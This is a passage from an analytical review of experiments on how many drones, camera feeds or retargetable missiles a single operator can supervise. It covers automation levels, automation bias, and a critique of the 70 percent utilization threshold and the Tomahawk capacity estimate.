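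Workload ratings in this experiment and the second were almost the same for four videos, 56 and 55, but for one video they were 43 with real footage and only 11 with simulated footage. Different people gave the ratings, which accounts for some of the gap. Picture quality probably mattered too, since operators rated the quality of the real video at an average of 2.06 out of 5. Poor footage may be tiring to search even in a single stream, so a capacity figure from clean simulated video could be a bad guide to a real camera.

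### How long a target stays on screen

Plantz and colleagues then examined which targets people missed. Across the 98 target presentations, the share of operators who found the target had a correlation of 0.53 with time on screen, only −0.17 with the number of videos, and almost none with target size. Time on screen alone accounted for about 28 percent of the variation in detection, and adding target size and the number of videos raised that only to 29 percent. In the first experiment, the correlation between time on screen and detection had been 0.70.

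Viewers had less time to search for the average target in the group footage, which weakens the case that the extra videos caused the drop from 78 to 68 percent. The paper cites a model by Wilson, Devitt and Maurer in which people almost never detect a target if they have less than 0.8 seconds to search for it. The probability of detection climbs steeply until about 3 seconds and slowly after that. The average target in the group footage, at 2.25 seconds, falls in the steep range, and the average target in the single videos is just past it. Detection would probably differ for that reason even if the extra videos had no effect.

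The analysis covered 98 presentations, but these were 49 different targets, each shown in a small and a large window, so they are not 98 independent pieces of evidence. Time on screen was also correlated with the number of videos, which makes their effects hard to separate. The two could also interact, because a short appearance matters more when the operator is looking elsewhere.

An operator who looks at each of four videos for one second in turn leaves each one unwatched for three seconds at a time. If targets appear at random times and stay visible for 2.25 seconds, about 19 percent will appear and disappear within that gap. With two videos the gap is one second, so the operator looks at the right video at least once while each target is visible. The Illinois pilots seemed to switch monitors about every three seconds. At that pace, four videos would each go unwatched for nine seconds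 at a time, and more than half of the 2.25-second targets would appear and disappear while their video was unwatched. The Air Force operators found 68 percent, so they must have scanned faster or noticed some targets with peripheral vision.

A drone's speed, height and camera angle determine how long a vehicle stays in view. Extra effort can help an operator scan faster but can't extend that time. At 22 knots a drone covers about 11 meters a second, so a target that is visible for 2.25 seconds stays in view for about 25 meters of flight. Flying more slowly gives the operator longer to look but covers less ground. A wider lens also keeps objects in view longer, but each one takes up fewer pixels. The camera in the first experiment had a 76-degree view, and the one in the third had a 30-degree view.

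The laboratory's own solution was replay, but its researchers worried that the extra windows would draw attention away from the live videos and add to the work. They also proposed a confirmation step, in which the operator checks a still image of whatever they just clicked. This should reduce false alarms, but they warned that it would slow the reports and might increase misses, because nobody watches the live video during the check. They saw little harm in the extra false alarms from small windows if a second person would review every report anyway.

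Researchers have since done little to map these limits more precisely. Guo, Li and colleagues wrote in *Determining Human Perceptual Envelope in Fixed Wing UAV Surveillance* (2024) that they knew of no earlier work that measured how hard drone video becomes to interpret at the extremes.

### When software watches the videos first

Since 2020, much of the research has moved away from the question of how many videos a person can watch. In *Interfaces for Presenting Summaries of Detections from Search and Rescue Drone Swarms*, Christensen and Gjela assume that one operator cannot watch live video from many drones, and design screens that summarize what an AI detector has found. When people do still watch video, researchers tend to keep the number of views small. *Cognitive Load-based Affective Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams (2023)* capped each person at five security-camera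 views, based on an earlier experiment by the same researchers.

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, tested people with four live videos and much more capable software than the Air Force's magenta corners. Their 41 participants averaged 24 years old, and most had little or no drone experience. They flew four simulated five-minute missions in which the drones photographed soldiers along four routes. The participants had to mark each soldier as friendly, enemy or neutral and then choose the route with the fewest enemies. By design, the software failed to photograph 2 of 26 soldiers in each mission and, in the conditions where it also classified them, mislabeled 2 of the 24 it had photographed.

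In one mission the software only took the photographs, and the participants did all the classifying. In another it also suggested a label, in a third it selected a label and waited for approval, and in a fourth it filed its own label, which the participant could change afterwards. The share of correct identifications was 84.3, 85.0, 89.1 and 88.5 percent, in that order, and workload scores were 61.2, 60.8, 54.0 and 52.6. Participants caught the largest share of the software's errors when it waited for their approval, and they left the most wrong labels in place when it filed its own.

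These scores show that participants added little to the software's accuracy. If the percentages cover all 26 soldiers, the software's labels alone would have scored 85 percent, or 22 correct. Participants who supervised it reached 88.5 percent, about one more soldier. The experiment had no condition without automatic detection, so it cannot show how well people would have searched four videos unaided. The researchers also excluded six people whose trust in the software, or habit of taking their own photographs, was far from the average. These people were the most likely to ignore the software or follow it blindly, so excluding them probably makes supervision look more consistent than it is.

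A photograph also removes the time limit that hurt the Air Force operators. The photograph of a soldier who was on screen for two seconds stays in a list until the participant gets to it. But this works only for soldiers the software detects. Those it misses still cross the live video in seconds, and the participant has to spot them while working through the list.

In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025) used six simulated drones and a real neural network that searched the camera images for missing people. They cite work in which models that performed as well as the best on standard test images still mistook rocks and tree limbs for people in real searches. They saw similar errors in their own simulated town, so they required the operator to approve every find.

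The system used two confidence thresholds. When the network's confidence passed the higher one, the drone stopped and waited for the operator. When it passed only the lower one, the drone searched around the object for a better view and sent an alert that expired after a while. If the new view raised the network's confidence enough, the drone stopped and waited. Otherwise it moved on. Stopping gave the operator as long as necessary to look, but the drone searched nothing while it waited. Operators could set both thresholds, and a low setting would produce more alerts than one person could handle.

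Barr and colleagues mainly wanted to test a second piece of software, which suggested what the operator should do next. In 20-minute missions with 18 to 20 people to find, operators with these suggestions found 20 percent more people and scanned 26 percent more of the area. The evidence that they found more people is weak, because the p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test and would be about 0.08 on the more usual two-sided test. Workload barely differed, at 57.5 with the suggestions and 58.9 without. The suggestions may have helped partly because operators rarely adjusted the search settings on their own. They changed them about 2 times per mission without suggestions and nearly 7 times with them.

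The operators estimated that they could manage 7.5 drones with the suggestions and 6.8 without, but every mission had six drones, so the experiment did not test these estimates. Rebensky and colleagues likewise used a fixed number, four. Neither study repeats the Air Force comparison of one, two and four videos, so neither shows at what number of drones a modern detector would no longer be enough. *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* comes closer, because its operators analyzed sensor data and checked the health of a growing number of drones. They coped fairly well with three and found more than six harder, but the difficulty came partly from coordinating the aircraft, which the Air Force operators never had to do.

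Software that finds targets does not always make the work feel lighter. Neither the magenta corners nor the suggestions in the six-drone search changed workload. Workload fell when Rebensky's software took over a step that participants would otherwise have done themselves, and *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response (2026)* reports lower ratings on all three of its workload scales when an AI assistant supported people in a simulated triage task. Screen layout also matters. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems (2021)*, the median workload rating was about 85 when people monitoring several drones had to look from the map to the video to understand several simultaneous events, and 74 when the map was enough.

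A newer system moves nearly all the searching to software. *UAV-SwarmAgent (2026)* turns one sentence from an operator into routes for up to five drones, and a vision-language model, which interprets pictures and text together, picks out frames that seem to show the incident. The operator doesn't have to give more instructions as drones are added, but must still check the frames. A typical mission produced 37 of them. The median share that showed the incident ranged from 57 percent for wildfires to 95 percent for oil spills, so at the lower figure about 16 of 37 frames would be false alarms. The system failed completely in 11 missions. In five of those, no drone flew over the incident, and in the other six, a drone did but the software reported nothing. No people took part in the tests, so nobody yet knows how quickly or how well an operator would sort the frames.

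## Up to five drones with software that proposes the decision

If software proposes what to do about a target as well as finding it, the operator only has to judge the proposal. This should take less time per drone and so let one operator manage more drones. Researchers have tested this by varying both the number of drones and how much authority the software had.

### Manual control, consent and exception with up to four drones

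Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, had operators find and destroy targets with up to four simulated drones. They compared manual control, management by consent (the software acts only if the operator approves) and management by exception (the software acts unless the operator objects). They also varied the decision aid's reliability.

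According to the summary by Chen and colleagues, operators working by consent destroyed the most targets per missile fired, and their drones took the least damage. They also had the best situation awareness, followed by operators working manually and then those working by exception. Situation awareness fell in all three conditions as the number of drones rose, and it fell most under manual control.

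The likely reason is that an operator running four drones by hand is too busy to keep track of them all, and one who only has to object has little reason to look. Under consent, nothing happens until the operator responds, so each proposal draws attention back to one of the drones. Exception made the work feel lighter, and operators tended to prefer it when the tasks were complex, but they settled for good-enough results and their performance suffered.

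When the aid was right 95 percent of the time, operators working by consent reported a higher workload than those working by exception, because they double-checked the proposals. Trust in the perfect aid rose with the number of drones under both consent and manual control, but trust in the imperfect aid fell as drones were added, under both consent and exception. The fall may simply reflect how many mistakes operators saw. If each drone generates ten proposals per mission, an operator with one drone gets one wrong proposal every two missions on average, and an operator with four drones gets two per mission.

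The efficiency score also favors caution. An operator who destroys four targets with four missiles scores 1.0, while one who destroys eight with ten scores only 0.8. Requiring approval for every shot could therefore raise the score even if operators destroyed fewer targets. This bias cannot explain the better situation awareness, so consent probably had a real advantage, but the efficiency score may exaggerate it.

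Ruff, Gloria Calhoun and colleagues ran a follow-up in 2004 in which software proposed new routes and target identifications for two or four drones. Chen and colleagues report that consent did not produce significantly better performance this time. Participants hardly used the automation in any condition, and only slightly more when time was short. Because they mostly did the work themselves, the experiment is a weak test of either arrangement.

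The follow-up also contradicted the expectation that exception would relieve operators under pressure. Their workload rose with time pressure under exception but stayed about the same under consent. This may be because operators who don't trust the software have to get to each proposal before its countdown ends under exception, while proposals under consent wait for an answer.

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, the 2007 review by Cummings and colleagues, cites both experiments as evidence that consent is superior. Chen and colleagues' account supports this only for the 2002 experiment, so the evidence for consent is weaker than the two citations suggest. The idea that a middle level of automation works best has nevertheless remained influential.

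### Three drones against five

The Air Force laboratory at Wright-Patterson had also compared two drones with four on a simulator called MIIIRO, and found no significant differences except in combination with other factors. *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles* (Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre, 2004) used the same simulator at the US Air Force Academy to compare three drones with five. The 24 cadets who took part, aged 18 to 22, had to perform every task perfectly in training before they could start. Each then completed one eight-minute trial with three drones and one with five, in an order that varied between cadets.

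One monitor showed a map with the drones' routes, and the other showed a queue of pictures that the drones had taken. The cadets had five tasks, in this order of priority:

1. Click on any unidentified aircraft and type a code word.
2. Accept or reject new routes that the software proposed. The cadets were to accept a route unless it passed through a threat zone or crossed another drone's route.
3. Pick out the enemy tanks in the pictures.
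4. Respond within ten seconds when a status light turned yellow, by clicking on it and copying a number. This stood in for a short checklist.
5. Count the symbols on the map that stood for fighter aircraft, artillery and missiles, and recall the totals afterwards.

| Measure | Three drones | Five drones |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy tanks correctly identified | 92% | 92% |
| Status-light tasks completed correctly | 91% | 71% |
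| Time to accept or reject a route (seconds) | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| Time to respond to an unidentified aircraft (seconds) | 8.5 | 11.9 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 5.67 | 4.46 |
| Workload rating | 4.17 | 6.96 |

With five drones, cadets failed to handle roughly three times as many status lights and took 40 percent longer to respond to unidentified aircraft, which was supposed to be their top priority. They identified tanks just as well, and the difference for tanks is the only one in the table that is not statistically significant.

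The deadlines probably explain much of this pattern. A picture stayed in the queue until the cadet got to it, so a busy cadet could identify its tanks late but still correctly. A cadet had only ten seconds to respond to a yellow light, so a late response counted as a failure. Nelson and colleagues do not report how long the pictures waited, although a delay of a minute or two could matter a lot if the tanks were moving. They also give no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear whether cadets with five drones marked more harmless tanks as enemies.

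The results for the software's proposals are also incomplete. The simulator recorded more than 70 measures, and the researchers analyzed four, including the time cadets took to judge a new route but not whether they judged it correctly. Cadets with five drones may have examined the routes as carefully as before but started later, or they may have let more bad routes through.

One group of cadets also saw the US military's standard map symbols, while the other saw stylized icons that looked more like the objects they represented. The researchers expected the icons to be easier to remember, but cadets made fewer recall errors with the standard symbols (0.80 versus 1.18 with three drones, and 2.40 versus 2.91 with five). Nelson and colleagues call the difference significant and suggest that the standard symbols, which had green blocks around them, stood out better from a cluttered map.

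That result is doubtful because some of the standard deviations in the paper are impossible. Whole-number error counts that average 0.80 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.40, but the paper gives 0.28. If the printed figures are really standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average, both differences between the symbol sets could be due to chance.

Nothing went wrong with the drones in these trials, and the room was quiet. The researchers suspected, but did not test, that a fire on board or a missile hit could reduce the workable number to two or three drones per operator.

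In *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (2009), Reynolds used the same simulator to compare consent with exception. The experiment also compared pilots, air traffic controllers and people with a background in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Reynolds found no significant differences in performance, workload or situation awareness, which is another reason not to treat the 2002 result as a general rule.

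### Automating one task but not the next

A real operator has several tasks, and designers can give the software more authority over some than others. Calhoun and colleagues at the Air Force laboratory studied this in a series of experiments, using a simulator that let them set a separate level of automation for each task. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarizes the experiments.

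In the first experiment, participants supervised one or three drones and planned routes with three levels of automation. They took longer at the high level of automation because the software sometimes made mistakes and they spent time checking its answers. A proposal saves time only if checking it is quicker than working out the answer, and here it was not. The researchers concluded that the display has to show the reasons for a proposal.

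In the next experiment, participants assigned new photography jobs to the drones and then always rerouted the drones to carry them out. Each task could have low or high automation, and participants finished both faster when the two levels matched. They were also better at analyzing images, a separate task that came up most often, probably because high automation gave them time to attend to new images promptly.

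Participants in that experiment found the work fairly easy, so the researchers repeated it with more frequent and harder tasks. Matching levels of automation again gave better results on several tasks. The researchers attributed the difference to mode errors, in which people act on a false belief about what the software is set to do. This complicates the common advice to automate some tasks heavily and leave others to people, because the operator has to remember which tasks are which.

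In the harder version, participants with high automation also became complacent, missing a routing error that came after a run of correct routes. When automation was low, the software's reliability mattered less, apparently because participants did more of the work themselves.

Another approach is to change the automation level during the mission. Calhoun and colleagues had the simulator raise the level for image analysis when a participant's performance dropped and lower it when performance recovered. Participants did better on images and other tasks than with a fixed level. But high automation itself improved their scores, so they rarely did badly enough for the level to come down again, and they tended to stay at the level where complacency was most likely. The researchers then made it easier for the level to fall, and participants analyzed images faster and more accurately than with a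 fixed level.

There is weaker evidence that matching automation to performance was what helped. A further experiment with 24 people found no significant difference between a group whose automation responded to performance and a group whose automation changed only as time passed. The changes themselves may have kept people alert, but the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

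When participants could choose the level of automation, highly extraverted people chose to have the software act unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted people chose to approve each action. Participants who set their own level were slightly better at noticing unexpected changes but slightly slower at analyzing images. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that choosing the level kept people engaged but added work.

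### How approval becomes a habit

Dunlap reported in 2006 on a system for controlling several armed drones by consent. The software proposed which targets to attack and which routes to take, and the operator could accept or reject each proposal or submit an alternative. Dunlap tested four, six and eight drones in increasingly complex settings, and the final design limited each operator to four drones.

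According to the 2007 review by Cummings and colleagues, operators in one of these experiments "had become attenuated to automatically accepting the usually correct proposals from the UCAVs" (unmanned combat aerial vehicles), although the system was designed around operator approval. As a result, they attacked more non-targets at the higher levels of automation. The review gives no rates, so the size of the effect is unknown. In another experiment, by Cummings and Mitchell, operators of four armed drones mistakenly destroyed more targets under management by exception, in which the software acts unless the operator vetoes it, than at lower levels of automation.

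Accepting every proposal from software that is right 95 percent of the time gives the right answer 95 percent of the time, so the habit has some logic. Chen and colleagues describe research in which people relied too heavily on automation when they had several tasks, but not when monitoring it was their only one. This suggests that adding drones could encourage automatic approval, because operators would have more to do. Time pressure can have a similar effect. In one simulation that they review, airline pilots working by consent often failed to notice conflicts before they approved an action, especially when the software did more than they expected.

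In a more recent four-drone experiment by Rebensky and colleagues, participants correctly identified more soldiers when the software picked the labels than when they picked the labels themselves, a statistically significant gain. Whether they approved the software's labels before filing or reviewed them afterwards made no statistically significant difference. Stress followed the same pattern.

When the software filed its own labels, participants left more of the wrong ones in place and found fewer of the soldiers it had failed to photograph. They found fewer of these soldiers even than when they had to label every photograph by hand, so they did not use the time the software saved them to search for what it had missed.

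Of the 41 participants, four chose the wrong route at the end of the mission when the software gave no help with labels, none when it only suggested labels, one when it waited for approval, and two when it filed its own labels. Rebensky and colleagues take this as support for the middle levels of automation, but the largest difference, four errors against none, would arise by chance about one time in eight.

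The experiment's most automated condition also differed from what the armed forces call management by exception, because it had no countdown and participants could correct a label at any time during the mission. A missile strike can't be corrected afterwards, so the experiment is a good guide to mapping suspected enemies but a poor guide to approving attacks.

Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, measured blind approval more directly. Their 28 participants, five of whom had experience as drone pilots or sensor operators, searched a simulated city for tornado survivors and delivered supplies to them. The software proposed flight paths in three-minute blocks of good and bad suggestions, but nobody told the participants that the quality would vary. Participants could open a suggestion to see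 its path before deciding. If they clicked "accept" without opening any, the system picked one of the listed suggestions at random.

Participants behaved more trustingly at moments when they rated their trust as high. They did significantly worse in the harder missions, which had eight drones instead of four. Those missions also had a search area nearly twice as large and more no-fly zones, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the extra drones.

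Experience may not make people quicker to lose trust. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes a simulation in which experienced fighter pilots monitored four drones for errors and chose one for a strike. Including an unreliable drone did not significantly lower their trust. The pilots may have sensibly judged each drone separately, or they may have reacted too slowly to the unreliable one.

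### What an approval is worth

An operator who approves proposals is really searching for errors, and errors are rare when the software is good. Suppose the software makes 100 proposals and 95 are right. An operator who catches three of the five errors but wrongly rejects two good proposals ends up with 96 correct decisions, one more than the software alone. If the operator wrongly rejects four, the total drops to 94, and approval has made things worse. In general,

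gain = (share of errors caught × error rate) − (share of good proposals rejected × success rate)

The more accurate the software, the fewer of its correct proposals the operator can reject before doing worse than the software alone. If the software is right 95 percent of the time and the operator catches 60 percent of its errors, that limit is about 3 percent of the correct proposals.

Approval also takes time. The Academy cadets needed 6.1 seconds per route with three drones, so a hundred such decisions would take about ten minutes. If the operator caught three errors among them, that would be more than three minutes of work per error caught. Judging a route by two simple rules is also easier than deciding whether a blurred vehicle is hostile.

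Some errors do more harm than others, however. If destroying the wrong vehicle is ten times as bad as letting a target go, an operator who catches three wrong attacks and blocks four good ones has prevented harm equal to 30 missed targets and caused four. Approval is then well worth the time, even though it lowers the share of correct decisions. For a proposed detour, where a mistake wastes a little fuel, approval may not be worth the time. This is a reason to choose between consent and exception according to the harm a wrong proposal could do. Rebensky and colleagues similarly recommend leaving detection to the software but requiring human approval for identification.

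This depends on the operator catching errors, and Dunlap's operators show how that ability can fade. One remedy is to make operators decide before they see the software's answer. Chen and colleagues describe target-recognition experiments in which people who decided first tended to stick to their own answer, even when the software's was better. People who saw the software's answer together with the picture tended to rely on it too much. Deciding first keeps the operator's judgment independent, but the operator then has to do the whole job, which removes most of the time savings that were supposed to let one person handle more drones.

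Another remedy, which Rebensky and colleagues propose for future research, is software that shows its confidence in each label, so that operators know which ones to review. If 20 of the 100 proposals are uncertain and contain four of the five errors, an operator who checks only those 20 can catch four errors with a fifth of the work, but the remaining error goes through unchecked. How often that would happen depends on how often real software is confident but wrong, which the experiments cannot measure because the researchers planted the mistakes themselves.

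## Experiments with up to sixteen missiles and munitions, and the seventy percent ceiling

The highest limits come from experiments in which operators neither flew the vehicles nor searched video for targets. In the best known, 42 US Navy personnel monitored 8, 12 or 16 simulated cruise missiles and redirected them in flight. *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) reported that performance dropped significantly with 16 missiles. This study is the main experimental evidence for the rule that operators do worse once they are busy more than 70 percent of the time. Cummings also led the 2007 review of multi-drone studies.

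### Redirecting missiles in flight

A Tomahawk can hit a target on land from about 1,000 miles away, to within meters. Nobody could change the course of the older versions after launch. The Tactical Tomahawk, which reached the fleet in 2004 (Druce, Grebe and Brewer, 2018, *Tomahawk Fleet Experimentation, Systems Engineering, and Delivering Capability to the Fleet*), can communicate in flight, so a controller can send it to a different target. The Navy envisaged strikes of up to 128 missiles and wanted some of them to circle until a target appeared. Monitoring and redirecting them was a new job, and nobody knew how many missiles one person could handle.

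A typical case is an anti-aircraft launcher whose position is unknown until it begins to transmit. The controller then has to choose a missile for it. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, break this decision into steps. The controller identifies the missiles that have enough fuel to reach the new target and the right warhead for it, then compares them, considering the original target that each would no longer hit. After the controller sends the order, the missile flies to the new target by itself.

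The controller never has to recognize the target in an image. Someone else has already found it and judged it hostile, and the controller receives it as a message and a symbol on a map. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* notes that the Tomahawk operators worked only in the outermost of the three control loops, managing the mission, while automation handled flight and navigation. Even in that loop, they did not have to judge images, a task that takes up much of a drone operator's attention. The experiment measures how many missiles one person can assign, so it gives little idea of how many camera feeds one person can watch.

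The designers also had to decide how much of the choice to leave to software. Cummings and Guerlain thought software should list the missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead, since checking 128 missiles by hand would overwhelm an operator. They were more cautious about letting it pick the best one, because it might not account for something an operator might know, for example, that intelligence officers expect another target to appear soon or that a certain missile has a failing radio link.

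They tested this on paper with 64 engineering students at the University of Virginia. One display showed a table of information about the missiles, and the other also marked suggested solutions with icons. They concluded that more automation did not necessarily improve decisions and that the suggestions could lead to automation bias, so they automated the retargeting decision as little as possible. Operators can handle fewer missiles this way because they have to think through every decision, but it avoids the habitual approvals that Dunlap found among operators of armed drones.

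### What the Navy personnel had to do

The simulator described in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) had two screens. One showed the missiles and targets on a map, with a time bar for each missile's launch, impact and remaining fuel. The other had a chat box and a "decision matrix" that listed the missiles available for retargeting and where each could go. The operators' main job was to monitor the missiles and redirect one when orders or the rules of engagement required it.

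The researchers varied the workload and scenario complexity as well as the number of missiles, according to *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*, by Lee, Kolling and Lewis. Operational tempo matters at least as much here as the number of missiles. If each retargeting decision takes a minute, the operator spends a quarter of the mission on decisions when a new target appears every four minutes and half when one appears every two minutes, even with the same number of missiles in the air.

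Extra missiles add less work than extra drones because the operator doesn't have to do anything for a missile that is on course. They mostly add options to compare when a target appears and more things to keep track of in between. By contrast, a drone with a camera produces new pictures every second, even when nothing is happening.

The chat box imitated the messaging that Navy ships already used. A simulated superior used it to ask questions such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by a certain time, or which missile could reach a certain target soonest. The researchers measured workload by how long an operator took to reply, and situation awareness by whether the reply was correct. Operators took longer to reply, indicating a higher workload, when they were retargeting, when the scenarios were more complex, and when there were more missiles.

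Many operators also answered all their chat messages before turning to an urgent retargeting decision, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them that retargeting came first and chat last. Cummings labeled operators "chatty" if they were still answering a message ten seconds after notice of a retargeting situation. These operators scored lower on a combined measure of decision speed and accuracy, with a correlation of −0.292.

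That is a modest effect, accounting for about 9 percent of the variation in scores, and the evidence for it is weaker than Cummings's p-value of 0.008 implies. A correlation of that size among 42 people would have a p-value of about 0.06. A value of 0.008 requires about 80 observations, so the analysis probably counted each person more than once. Cummings called the analysis exploratory because the researchers had not planned it.

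If the effect is real, some of the operators' mistakes came from doing the wrong task first, and a better message screen might have raised the number of missiles they could manage. Chat has also been a burden in real operations. Navy ships relied on it during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and Cummings mentions a military spokesman who said managing it was sometimes a "nightmare."

### Why the limit came out at twelve

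With 16 missiles, operators did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had significantly worse situation awareness. Twelve was the largest number the researchers tested without these declines. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, later wrote that simulations had shown operators controlling 1 to 12 drones, citing the Tomahawk experiment as one of three sources for that range.

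Nobody tested 13, 14 or 15 missiles, so the drop could have begun anywhere between 12 and 16. It could also have begun before 12 and been too small to detect with 42 participants. The researchers set the limit where the loss became statistically significant, which depends partly on the number of participants. A commander would care how many targets are missed or how many minutes late a missile arrives, and on that basis might accept the loss at 16 or reject the performance at 12.

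Cummings and Guerlain found support for their results in research on air traffic control, where controllers did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. Controllers and missile operators both monitor many moving objects and intervene occasionally, but only controllers have to keep the objects apart, and each new aircraft can conflict with every one already there. The similarity between the numbers may therefore be partly coincidence. The air traffic research also doesn't show where performance starts to fall between about 11 and 17.

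The evidence on situation awareness is also mixed. In 2004, Cummings reported no significant differences in situation awareness between workload levels, and suggested that the chat questions were not sensitive enough or that the chat had made some people lose track. The 2007 paper reported a significant loss with 16 missiles. Both findings can be true if the 2004 analysis compared busy scenarios with quiet ones and the 2007 analysis compared different numbers of missiles. Even so, because the measure gave no clear answer in 2004, the 2007 result is weak evidence for a limit.

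A more serious problem is that a similar experiment did not confirm the effect of missile numbers. Jones and Guerlain (2004), in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, gave 42 University of Virginia students 8, 12 or 16 missiles, with or without the decision matrix. The matrix helped, but the results "failed to verify previous missile loading estimates." Stephanie Guerlain took part in both studies, so unfamiliarity with the simulator is unlikely to explain the difference. Students may respond to extra missiles differently from Navy personnel, or the scenarios may have been easier.

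A limit of about twelve is therefore plausible for people redirecting largely self-guiding missiles at the tempo the researchers chose. That limit is much less certain than its frequent citation suggests, and it does not apply to drones whose operators must also identify targets.

### Where the 70 percent figure comes from

Cummings and Mitchell wrote that "operators working beyond 70% utilization experience significantly degraded performance," and that several studies had demonstrated this. They cited the Tomahawk experiment, a 1983 book by W. B. Rouse, and a 1978 paper by D. K. Schmidt about the workload of air traffic controllers.

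Schmidt's paper, the oldest, treats an air traffic controller's tasks like customers waiting for a clerk. Schmidt measured how long tasks took in simulated air traffic control, then used a queueing model to calculate how long they would wait. According to Lee and colleagues, the average delay rose rapidly as the share of time the controller was busy went from 65 to 75 percent.

The early figure of about 70 percent concerned how long tasks waited, not how well controllers did them. It came from a model in which delay rises slowly at first and then steeply, with no sudden change at 70 percent. A planner could therefore set the controller's load higher or lower, depending on how long tasks can wait.

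Rouse's book, *Systems Engineering Models of Human-Machine Interaction*, is about mathematical models of people working with machines. It may give good theoretical reasons to keep operators busy less than 100 percent of the time, but it is not a separate experiment that tested operators above and below 70 percent.

Of the three sources, only the Tomahawk experiment compared utilization with how well people performed. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that 70 percent was a "valid threshold" for predicting a significant drop in performance, and that it could be general enough to help decide how many people a system needs. The word "valid" suggests that they took the figure from the earlier work and found that their data agreed with it, rather than finding it by looking for the point where performance broke down.

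Comparing people above and below 70 percent utilization cannot show that 70 percent is a threshold. If performance declines steadily as people get busier, those above any dividing line will do worse than those below it, so the same data could also seem to confirm a threshold of 60 or 80 percent. To locate a threshold, researchers have to measure performance at many levels of utilization and show that it declines more steeply beyond one of them.

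Lee and colleagues came closer to doing this, though with a simplified air traffic control game. Their 28 participants, from the University of Pittsburgh's student community, had to set the speed of each new aircraft so that it would not collide with another. Periods of continuous work alternated with breaks of between 8 and 30 seconds, which gave 33 different levels of utilization from about 33 to 90 percent. The probability of an error rose in a straight line:

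error probability = 0.235 + 0.136 × utilization

By this formula, participants made errors on about 28 percent of decisions at one-third utilization, 33 percent at 70 percent utilization and 36 percent at 90 percent. They made more errors when they were busier, as the rule predicts, but the error rate did not change abruptly at 70 percent.

This is not strong evidence against a threshold either. Lee and colleagues calculated utilization from the start of each participant's latest break, so it rose as the participant kept working. A participant at 90 percent had therefore worked longer without a pause than one at 50 percent, which could explain the extra errors. The task was also hard enough that people made many errors even when they had plenty of time. Operators who make few errors under those conditions might do well until they run out of spare time, then get worse quickly.

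The experiment did suggest that the effect of being busy wears off. Participants made errors at about the same rate early and late in a session, and working for a long stretch before a break did not make them perform worse after it. This is encouraging for operators who have short lulls, but the sessions lasted no more than 20 minutes and a drone shift lasts hours.

### What counts as busy

Cummings and Mitchell count perception, thinking and action as busy time, so a Tomahawk operator studying the map to see whether a missile will arrive on time is busy. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft* (2010) defines utilization as time spent addressing an issue, as opposed to waiting or monitoring for the next event, so the same operator may count as idle.

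The choice of which work to count can move an operator across the 70 percent threshold. Suppose an operator spends 15 minutes of a 30-minute mission making retargeting decisions and answering messages, and another 9 minutes studying the map. Utilization is 50 percent if only the decisions and messages count, and 80 percent if map study counts too. A manager who applies the 70 percent rule would add missiles in the first case and remove some in the second.

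It is also difficult to measure when an operator is studying the map. Software can record when an operator opens a message or sends an order, but not whether an operator looking at the screen is thinking about the task. Eye trackers help, but they only record where the operator is looking.

Cummings and Mitchell themselves called utilization a "gross measure" because it does not distinguish between kinds of work. An operator who answers chat while a target waits has the same utilization as one who deals with the target. Lee and colleagues add that average utilization hides how work is spread over time. An operator who works for 14 minutes and rests for 6 has the same 70 percent utilization as one who twice works for 7 minutes and rests for 3. But Lee's participants performed about equally well under different patterns.

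The Defense Intelligence Agency's document omits these qualifications. It considers whether one astronaut could control a fleet of unmanned spacecraft several decades from now, and it describes the fall in performance at around 70 percent as a general observation about control and supervisory tasks. It also gives a limit of 16 for craft that need only simple choices of destination, 7 for moderately complex piloting or missions, and 4 for complex mixtures of craft. If the figure of 16 comes from the Tomahawk experiment, the document presents the number at which operators did significantly worse as the number they can manage.

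The threshold is still somewhat useful for planning, because operators need spare time for tasks that arrive unpredictably. A plan that fills 95 percent of an operator's time will produce long waits. But in the Tomahawk experiment, operators with more missiles probably also had busier missions, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from lack of time and how much from having more to remember. Later experiments separated the two by keeping the number of vehicles fixed and changing how busy the operators were.

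### Sixteen munitions and nearly every target attacked

The fourth experiment by Carretta and colleagues used as many vehicles as the Tomahawk experiment but had a different result. It simulated wide area search munitions, a planned cross between a drone and a bomb that would search for targets and then attack them. Twelve men aged 20 to 45, all civilian or military staff at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, controlled 4, 8 or 16 of the munitions.

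Unlike the Tomahawk operators, these men had to judge images. For each possible target they saw still laser radar pictures from the top, side, front and back, which they could compare with example pictures on a poster beside the computer. They decided whether the target was of high or low priority, assigned a munition to it and authorized the attack. They were also supposed to make all the munitions strike at nearly the same time, so the enemy could not react to the first explosion.

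In the manual condition, the operators sent each munition separately and tried to time the strikes themselves. In the cooperative condition, they authorized the whole attack at once and software coordinated the flight paths. Each man completed nine scored trials in each of the six combinations of control condition and number of munitions. The planning time per munition in the table is total planning time divided by the number of munitions.

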